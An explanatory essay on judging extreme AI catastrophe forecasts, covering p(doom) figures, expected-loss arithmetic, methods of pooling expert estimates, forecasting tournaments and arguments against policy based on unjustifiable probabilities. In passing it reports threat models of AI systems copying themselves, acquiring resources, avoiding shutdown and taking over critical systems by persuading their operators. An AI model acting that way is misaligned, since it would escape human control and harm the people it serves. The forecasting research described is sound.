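# How to weigh extreme catastrophic forecasts when experts disagree

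## What an extreme forecast says and what it means to act on it

An extreme forecast is a claim that a disaster affecting a large share of humanity is likely enough to warrant action. People have made such forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and the climate. Current disputes mostly concern artificial intelligence, where researchers and executives give estimates of p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing extinction or something comparable. These estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, has put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The argument reached the general public in September 2026, when a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of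 AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

### Likelihood, support and action

Anyone who hears an extreme forecast has to judge how likely the disaster is, how well supported the figure is, and what to do. People discussing AI risk often mix up these judgments. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). These remarks are compatible, since the first is about likelihood and the second is about how well supported any estimate can be. Neither settles whether a government should slow AI development, which also depends on the downsides of slowing down and whether it would work.

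A credence is how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is equally willing to bet on rain tomorrow and on drawing a red card from a full pack has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The usual check on a person's credences is calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. This check needs a long run of forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody will ever have one for human extinction.

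Two forecasts can give the same probability but rest on very different evidence. A surgeon who has lost five of her last hundred patients and a surgeon about to try an operation that nobody has attempted may both tell a patient that the risk of death is 5%. Bodies that brief governments have rules to stop readers from confusing how probable an event is with how well supported the estimate is. The *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) require intelligence analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement, and forbid them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017), written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), similarly has climate scientists rate confidence in words, based on the quality of the evidence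 and the degree of agreement, and give likelihood separately as a probability.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a die. A player has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6, if the hidden faces are all blank, to 4/6, if they all have stars. CSET calls the lower figure Belief, because the evidence positively supports it, and the upper figure Plausibility, because the evidence doesn't rule it out. The gap between them comes from ignorance, and it closes to a single probability once the player has seen all six faces. In CSET's view, most of the evidence about AI is still missing, and an analyst who reports only a single figure like the 1/3, without the range, omits the most useful information.

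Most familiar risk figures are based on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of other drivers in the same city, and can narrow the set by age or type of car. Choosing different records might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on which cases are chosen. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) selected and combined cases in different ways and got estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

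The economist Knight (1921) gave this contrast its classic terms in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for situations where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group in this way. Roulette involves risk, but on a strict reading, as MIT News explains, almost everything outside the casino is uncertainty. Knight added a qualification that supports putting a number on AI extinction even so. When a person faces a single case on its own merits, he wrote, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable; the person forms an estimate and treats it like any other probability. He thought truly isolated cases were rare, since most of us meet similar decisions again, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. A gamble with the survival of the species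 would seem to fit that exception.

Deep uncertainty is a broader term, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the outcomes. For example, when a coastal town plans a sea wall, its engineers might disagree about which model of the ice sheets to use and how likely a two-metre rise in sea level is, while its residents might disagree about whether keeping a beach matters more than keeping their cellars dry.

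### Which disaster, and by when

A forecast is hard to use if nobody can mark it right or wrong. Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of expert predictions, noticed that many of them were too vague to score. For example, a warning that a country may soon face a currency crisis cannot be proved wrong if nobody has defined a crisis or set a date. Tetlock's remedy was to tie every forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Much of the talk about AI doom has neither. Axios notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Numbers that look comparable may describe different events. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) sets Hinton's 10–20% beside a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton's range is for human extinction,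 while Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", so comparing them doesn't show which man is more worried.

Extinction means that no people are left. Forecasting studies commonly define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today. It would be the worst event in recorded history, but humanity could recover, as Europe did from proportionally heavier losses in the Black Death. Permanent loss of control means that AI systems, or whoever commands them, make the decisions that matter and people can never regain that power. It need not kill anyone. The philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that analysts of existential risk worry at least as much about outcomes like this, which leave survivors but would be similarly bad, so a definition limited to extinction misses part of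 what concerns them.

These distinctions change the numbers a great deal. Freitas-Groff's reference classes put the chance of extinction at no more than 1 in 6, but the chance of AI controlling the resources that humans now hold at between 5% and 60%. A low bar for disaster easily produces alarming percentages. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. "Catastrophic" there meant more than a million deaths, a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, an amount of damage that one severe hurricane can do.

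The probability in a forecast depends on its deadline and its assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts on a standing panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Assuming slow progress in AI, their median estimate was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, it was 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the panel's forecast for this event as either 0.08% or 10%.

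Forecasts also rest on easily overlooked assumptions about what people will do in the meantime. In the Queensland survey, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5 when the experts assumed that governments and companies would adopt pragmatic safeguards. Some of the institute's panellists doubted that deaths would ever reach a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A forecast that is low for this reason is a poor argument against such rules. The relevant figure for deciding whether to restrain a technology is the chance of disaster if nobody restrains it.

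### The arithmetic of acting

The simplest link between a probability and an action is expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) gives the example that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure is an average over futures where everyone dies and futures where the disaster never comes, and the effort doesn't save eight million people in any one of them.

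In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith use the same multiplication to derive a rule for action. If six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. If they stay put and the wolf is real, it takes three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying put costs $600p on average, while running costs $60 whether or not there is a wolf. The villagers should therefore run whenever p is above 10%. This is the break-even probability, above which protection is worth its price. The shepherd boy should shout even when he thinks a wolf is quite unlikely, and up to 90% of his alarms may then be false without his having made a mistake.

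Suppose a government must choose between proceeding with a dangerous technology and restraining it. Restraint causes a loss of 2 units, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000. Restraint only halves the probability of catastrophe, from p to p/2, whereas the villagers could count on saving the flock. That leaves three possible states of the world.

| | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe only if we proceed | Catastrophe either way |
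|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − p | p/2 | p/2 |
| Proceed | 0 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Restrain | −2 | −2 | −1002 |

Proceeding has an expected loss of 1000p units. Restraint loses 2 units in every case and leaves half the danger in place, so its expected loss is 2 + 500p. Restraint is better when 1000p exceeds 2 + 500p, which happens when p exceeds 0.4%. If p is 0.1%, the expected loss is 1 unit from proceeding and 2.5 from restraint. If p is 1%, the expected losses are 10 and 7.

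The units and the halving are invented, and different inputs move the break-even point a long way. It would be 4% if restraint cost 20 units, and 20% if restraint removed only a hundredth of the danger. Two people with the same p can therefore disagree about what to do, because one of them thinks restraint would cost far more or doubts that it would work.

The government can err by acting on a threat that was not real (a false alarm) or by failing to act on one that was (a missed warning). In a thousand such decisions with p at exactly 0.4%, there would be 996 with no catastrophe coming, two where it comes despite restraint, and two where restraint prevents it. A government that always restrains wastes 2 units 998 times and saves 998 units twice, so both totals are 1,996. At the break-even point, a sensible policy therefore looks almost the same as repeated needless panic, and a long list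 of false alarms is not enough to show that the people who raised them judged badly.

False alarms also lead people to stop listening to warnings, an effect the table leaves out. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that more people obey warnings when the forecaster requires a higher probability before issuing them. In their simplest version, the best threshold for a warning rises to about 58%, even when protection costs almost nothing. But that result depends on confident forecasts being as common as doubtful ones. For rare, extreme events and a public with little patience for false alarms, they found that raising the threshold to around 60% cut average costs by less than 5%.

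Credible forecasts fall on both sides of a threshold like 0.4%. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the 1,000 units stand for that event, the same arithmetic implies that the concerned group should choose restraint and the sceptics should proceed. Many disagreements over p(doom) don't change the decision. Forecasts of 3% and 30% differ tenfold but both lead to restraint here, while the much smaller gap between 0.2% and 0.6% reverses the decision.

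There are five main views on what to do when experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. One is to combine the estimates of many experts and forecasters into a figure more accurate than most of them could produce alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not impose burdensome restrictions based on a probability that forecasters cannot justify to the people who would bear the burden. Others multiply probability by loss and accept that even a small and uncertain probability can justify a large effort when the loss is vast enough. Advocates of precaution think a plausible enough threat of grave harm warrants protection before anyone can reliably estimate its probability. Others consider the full range of probabilities the evidence allows and look for a policy that works tolerably well across that range.

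## Pooling the judgements of experts and forecasters

Hinton's 10–20% estimate of the risk of human extinction is already a pooled figure. His independent assessment is above 50%, as the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hinton has said he gives a lower number because people whose views he takes seriously think the risk is smaller. Advocates of pooling think an outsider should give even more weight to other people's estimates. They argue that someone who has never studied the subject has no independent assessment worth defending, so the best available estimate is some combination of those made by people who have.

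### Why other people's estimates should count

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who have always been about equally reliable at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should treat the two answers as about equally likely, even though one of them may have made no mistake.

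Adam Elga supports the same conclusion by supposing that one of the friends favours her own answer whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, even if nobody had checked a bill, she would have to conclude that she had been right in most of them and was therefore the better calculator. That is absurd, because disagreement alone is no evidence of which friend is more reliable.

Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the bill itself. If the numbers on it add up to $43 a head, the friend who added them correctly has better grounds for her answer than the friend who made a mistake, and she shouldn't give up half her confidence because of it. Kelly treats peers' opinions as further evidence, to be weighed together with the evidence the peers were judging. He accepts that when many people independently reach the same view, their agreement can outweigh one person's own reading of the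 evidence.

Kelly's objection has less force for a minister who can't judge whether a neural network is likely to acquire dangerous goals, and who therefore has little to go on except what informed people think. Elga's own qualification is a bigger problem for pooling. He pointed out that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, and so don't regard each other as peers. If the camps in the AI dispute are like this, his rule doesn't require their members to give each other's views equal weight, and the minister has to decide which of them to treat as equally reliable.

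The other argument for pooling is that averages tend to be accurate. In 1907 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox from a competition at a country fair, and found that the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight. Averaging helps with probabilities too. Suppose two forecasters give rain a 40% and an 80% chance, and it rains. A common way to score them is to square the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which gives errors of 0.36 and 0.04, or 0.20 on average. The mean forecast of 60% has an error of only 0.16. The difference of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and the same is true for any number of forecasters, whether or not it rains. The mean therefore always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows as their forecasts spread further apart.

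The identity doesn't guarantee that the mean beats the best forecaster, who in this example did much better. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If a false belief had led all the visitors to the fair to overestimate the ox's weight, their average would have been too high as well.

### How the method of averaging changes the answer

Suppose four equally respected forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. Their mean is about 5.9%, and their median, the midpoint between the middle two, is 1.7%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the four odds together, taking the fourth root and converting the result back to a probability gives about 0.74%. The mean of the same four forecasts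 is about eight times that.

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the four forecasters has the right model of the world but doesn't know which one. Each forecast then has a one-in-four chance of being right, so the overall probability is their average, 5.9%. Using the mean probability also gives the same expected loss as averaging the losses that the four forecasters expect. Its drawback is that one person can largely determine it. In a group of four, a single forecast of 20% guarantees a mean of at least 5%, even if the other three consider the disaster impossible.

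The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who sees the forecasts as noisy readings of the same evidence, each wrong by some factor. On this scale 0.01% and 0.4% are further apart than 3% and 20%, because the odds differ by a factor of 40 in the first pair and 8 in the second. If all four forecasters read a report that triples their odds, the pooled odds triple too. This isn't true of the arithmetic mean, which rises from 5.9% to 13.1%, whereas tripling the pooled odds would give 15.7%. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low forecasts, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero.

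The median protects against careless or strategic answers, since forecasters at either end can't move it by exaggerating. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 20% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 0.74% |
| The highest rises to 40% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 0.94% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 0.24% |

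For ordinary events, researchers can test which pooling method works best. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested methods on geopolitical questions and got better results than the plain mean by averaging on the odds scale and then pushing the result further from 50%. This push makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, because someone who had all the pieces would be more confident than any of them. It would lower the 0.74% from the four forecasts above still further. But if the forecasters all rely on the same few arguments, there is no reason to push the result, and researchers can't test whether doing so improves forecasts of extinction.

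In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to restrain a technology, the break-even probability was 0.4%, so restraint is the better choice under all three averages. If restraint cost 5 units instead of 2, the break-even probability would be 1%. Restraint would then still be the better choice under the mean and the median, but proceeding would be better under the geometric mean.

In real surveys, the mean forecast can be far above the median. In 2023 a survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer among the 1,321 people who responded to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A journalist could report either figure as what AI researchers think. A minister calculating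 expected loss would want the mean, but would also want to know how many of the high answers were serious.

### What experts and forecasters have estimated

The most elaborate attempt to pool informed opinion on human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how it brought together specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and later worked in mixed teams whose members tried to persuade one another. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction soon enough to reward its accuracy, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

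The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The groups argued for months, with money offered for persuasive reasoning, but their forecasts barely converged. The gap extended beyond AI. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts across all the fields put extinction from any cause at 6% and superforecasters at 1%.

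The forecasts behind these medians vary enormously, and much more within groups than between them. Seven people gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, which would have made the geometric mean of everyone's odds zero. The middle 90% of the other forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%.

More recently, the same institute has repeatedly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's founding paper, covers 339 experts. Across all the questions, about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The spread of the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

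A pooled figure also depends on what the experts are told to assume. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel in May and June 2026, the median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 2% assuming slow AI progress and 10% assuming rapid progress. That gap is almost as wide as the one between superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the median was 15% assuming rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI assuming rapid progress, and roughly 30% assuming slow progress.

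Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely on smaller disasters than on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The low estimates of extinction risk that superforecasters gave in 2022 therefore can't be explained by a general belief that AI is harmless. They disagree with the AI experts mostly about how likely a serious accident is to escalate until it kills everyone.

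The University of Queensland's figures for 24 kinds of AI risk show a similar pattern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk within their field. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities the highest probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years, at 21.5%.

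The experts mostly agreed that the typical harm would be "substantial", the middle level. They disagreed most about how many points to put on the worst level. This disagreement was greater for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power than for areas like cybercrime, where past cases can inform estimates. The published percentages are means, so experts who put many points on the worst level strongly influenced them. The threshold for "catastrophic" was also fairly low, and Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a much higher threshold produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

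The newest survey of AI researchers covers policy as well as danger. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is useful evidence about what researchers want, but it can't replace a probability in the calculation, because a researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely might still favour slowing down if she sees few drawbacks to it.

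### What the two sides disagree about

If the two camps disagreed only because they had read different things, pooling would be needed only until they had talked. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by pairing 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, with 11 people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

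The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. This small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

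The groups' different expectations for the next few years also explain little of their disagreement. One of the questions expected to narrow the gap most was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Events up to 2030 will therefore probably not show which camp is right about 2100.

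The participants disagreed mainly about what would happen later: how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of other species, in which the arrival of humans, who were more intelligent, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics, who thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future.

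Much of the disagreement disappeared when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics' median probability of extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore depends heavily on the deadline and on the definition of existential catastrophe, which in this study meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

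In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached similar conclusions from very different material. They used language models to extract conclusions and the premises behind them from what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast said about AI, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic. The two arguments contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships.

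LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to keep pace, as spam filters did. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks keeping them safe would require software that stays free of errors for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, the study is consistent with the institute's finding that the dispute is mainly about causes and forecasts.

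This partly supports pooling. The two sides disagree about what will happen, so at least one is mistaken about the facts, and an average is a reasonable hedge for someone who can't tell which. If they disagreed about what is valuable, an average of their probabilities would have no clear meaning. But the average describes neither side's view. The mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Hardly anyone in the study would recognise either number as their own opinion. An outsider who adopts one of them knows less than one who remembers that there are two camps and why they differ.

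### Whose estimates belong in the pool

A pooled figure depends at least as much on whose judgements are pooled as on the formula. Suppose the disaster to avoid is extinction, with the break-even probability of 0.4% from the earlier example. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction at 3%, which favours restraint, while its superforecasters put it at 0.38%, which narrowly favours proceeding. The experts know more about the technology, but the superforecasters have a better general forecasting record. Neither qualification clearly outweighs the other for a disaster that has never happened.

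People who become experts on extinction also tend to be those who already thought it worth worrying about. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually committed to the subject. The 2023 follow-up recruited its concerned participants through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruists more widely. This was sensible for studying a disagreement, but it makes the results a poor estimate of what experts as a whole believe.

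Other groups give very different answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the mean for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who choose to attend and partly to changes in the question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) covers national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of global leadership in AI.

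O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised the practice of asking for extinction probabilities. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the reverse. The answers date from the summer of 2024, before there were models that reason at length. They also don't contradict the more alarming surveys as directly as they seem to. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

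Low response rates make all these figures less certain. The organisers of the 2023 survey invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined because he thought many of the questions reflected the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse. When such people decline, the pool loses answers that would have lowered the average. If those who didn't reply would have averaged 2%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 4% instead of 16.2%. Nobody knows what they would have said, and some worried people may not have replied either. In the Delphi study, 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track completed the survey, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who put themselves forward may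 be more concerned than their peers.

Even a perfectly representative pool can count the same information more than once. Suppose the forecaster who said 20% in the four-person example persuades two newcomers with no evidence of their own to say 20% too. The mean of the six forecasts rises to 10.6%, the median to 11.5% and the geometric mean of the odds to 2.3%. Double counting can also lower the average. Hinton has already lowered his public figure to account for the views of less worried people, so an analyst who averages it with theirs counts their views twice. The problem is even plainer with AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 of them, but they learned from much of the same text, so it provides far fewer than 241 independent forecasts.

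People in the AI dispute do influence one another. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether other people they respected would change their minds by 2030. The institute thought this was mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. But because of this influence, a hundred similar estimates from one community may contain only a few independent judgements. An analyst can reduce the problem by asking for estimates before any discussion, or by grouping people who rely on the same argument and giving the group one vote. Both remedies require someone to examine the reasons behind the estimates, which pooling was supposed to make unnecessary for outsiders.

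Yudkowsky and Soares don't think disagreement among experts should comfort anyone. They argue that experts in a mature technical field don't differ this widely about how their own machines work. Almost every scientist on the Manhattan Project, they say, would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic, whereas the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for modern AI are split two to one on the danger. In their view, an immature field is normally safe, because people who don't understand atoms can't build an atomic bomb, but AI companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding them. They compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about the basic principles.

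*If Anyone Builds It* doesn't treat disagreement as proof that AI will kill everyone, and an immature field is a weak basis for very high estimates as well as very low ones. But the arithmetic of pooling does support the narrower claim that disagreement isn't reassuring. If four forecasters all said 1.7%, their mean would be 1.7%. The four in the example have the same median, but their mean is 5.9%, because an estimate can be at most 1.7 percentage points below the median but can be far above it. For anyone who calculates expected loss from the mean, that much disagreement around the same median strengthens the case for protection.

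## The case against policy built on probabilities no one can justify

In a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority of its own. In their example, two people announce an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, and the natural response is to ask for their evidence before averaging their figure with other people's. They also argue that pooling forecasts doesn't add authority, because forecasters with no evidence may all share the same biases. Their argument returned to the news in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026) called that kind of figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

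Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction forecasts to set public policy. They don't object to the forecasts as research, and they think private companies may find them useful. A tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore the tip. But people have to obey laws, so a government that acts on a forecast has to explain the forecast to them, which it can only do if the forecaster has explained it first.

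### Past cases, models and track records

A forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic can point to similar past cases, derive the probability from a model they both trust, or cite a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for human extinction from AI.

Past cases are a good guide to a future event when very similar processes produce both. Coin tosses meet this standard almost perfectly, and car accidents meet it well enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to match with past cases. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Philip Tetlock suggests that a forecaster could still have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Human extinction caused by AI resembles past events much less. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animals, the Industrial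 Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these cases whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most uncertain about.

They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. One reader of AI as Normal Technology proposed using meetings between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, which would suggest a high risk. Using the arrival of electricity and the internet instead would suggest a very low one. The historical record doesn't show which set of events AI resembles more.

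A trusted model can justify a probability in place of past cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar that night at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. The only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust contains it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroids are the only extinction threat whose probability can be estimated by combining past cases with theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can measure how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. Suppose they become eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy, and an impact of a certain size happens once a year. An impact a million times as energetic should then happen about once in 260,000 years, even though nobody has seen one. Data from nuclear tests and some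 physics show roughly how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. The estimate still depends on the pattern continuing beyond the observed impacts, but a sceptic can check each step.

Nobody has an equivalent model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must perform as many calculations as a brain, and then assuming how many a brain performs. These assumptions are much shakier than those about asteroids. Even if they were right, they would only help to predict when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

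The remaining possible justification is the forecaster's record. Nobody would trust a forecaster's prediction that aliens will land within a year just because she had called many elections correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of human extinction from AI are just as far from the questions on which forecasters have shown skill. They also calculate that ordinary scoring would fail to reveal a habit of overestimating the probability of very rare events.

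Critics argue that a forecast is only a guess without cases, a model or a relevant record to support it. The forecasts in the 2022 tournament varied enormously, and the written reasons for them didn't rest on quantitative models. Some participants suggested that AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The critics don't object to such speculation, but they think it gives a forecaster no better basis for a probability than anyone else has.

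Policymakers may also misread the number. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that description only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

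### What a government owes the people it restricts

A poorly supported probability might still be the best one available, so its weakness alone doesn't show that governments shouldn't restrict people because of it. To reach that conclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor add the political premise that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The businesses and researchers who rely on these models would lose them now, because of a possible disaster that many informed people don't expect.

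Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction. Anyone who cites a high estimate to justify one must defend that estimate, including against the suspicion that it is inflated. Opponents don't have to defend a low estimate to the same standard. If someone demanded restrictions because the risk was low, they say, the burden would be reversed.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, uses the premise against cost-benefit analysis as well. It says that requiring a licence to develop an AI model might cost as much money as paying for better defences, but that only the licence takes away a freedom, and it is unclear how to price that loss. It also reports that many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was exceeding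 its authority on the basis of unconvincing arguments.

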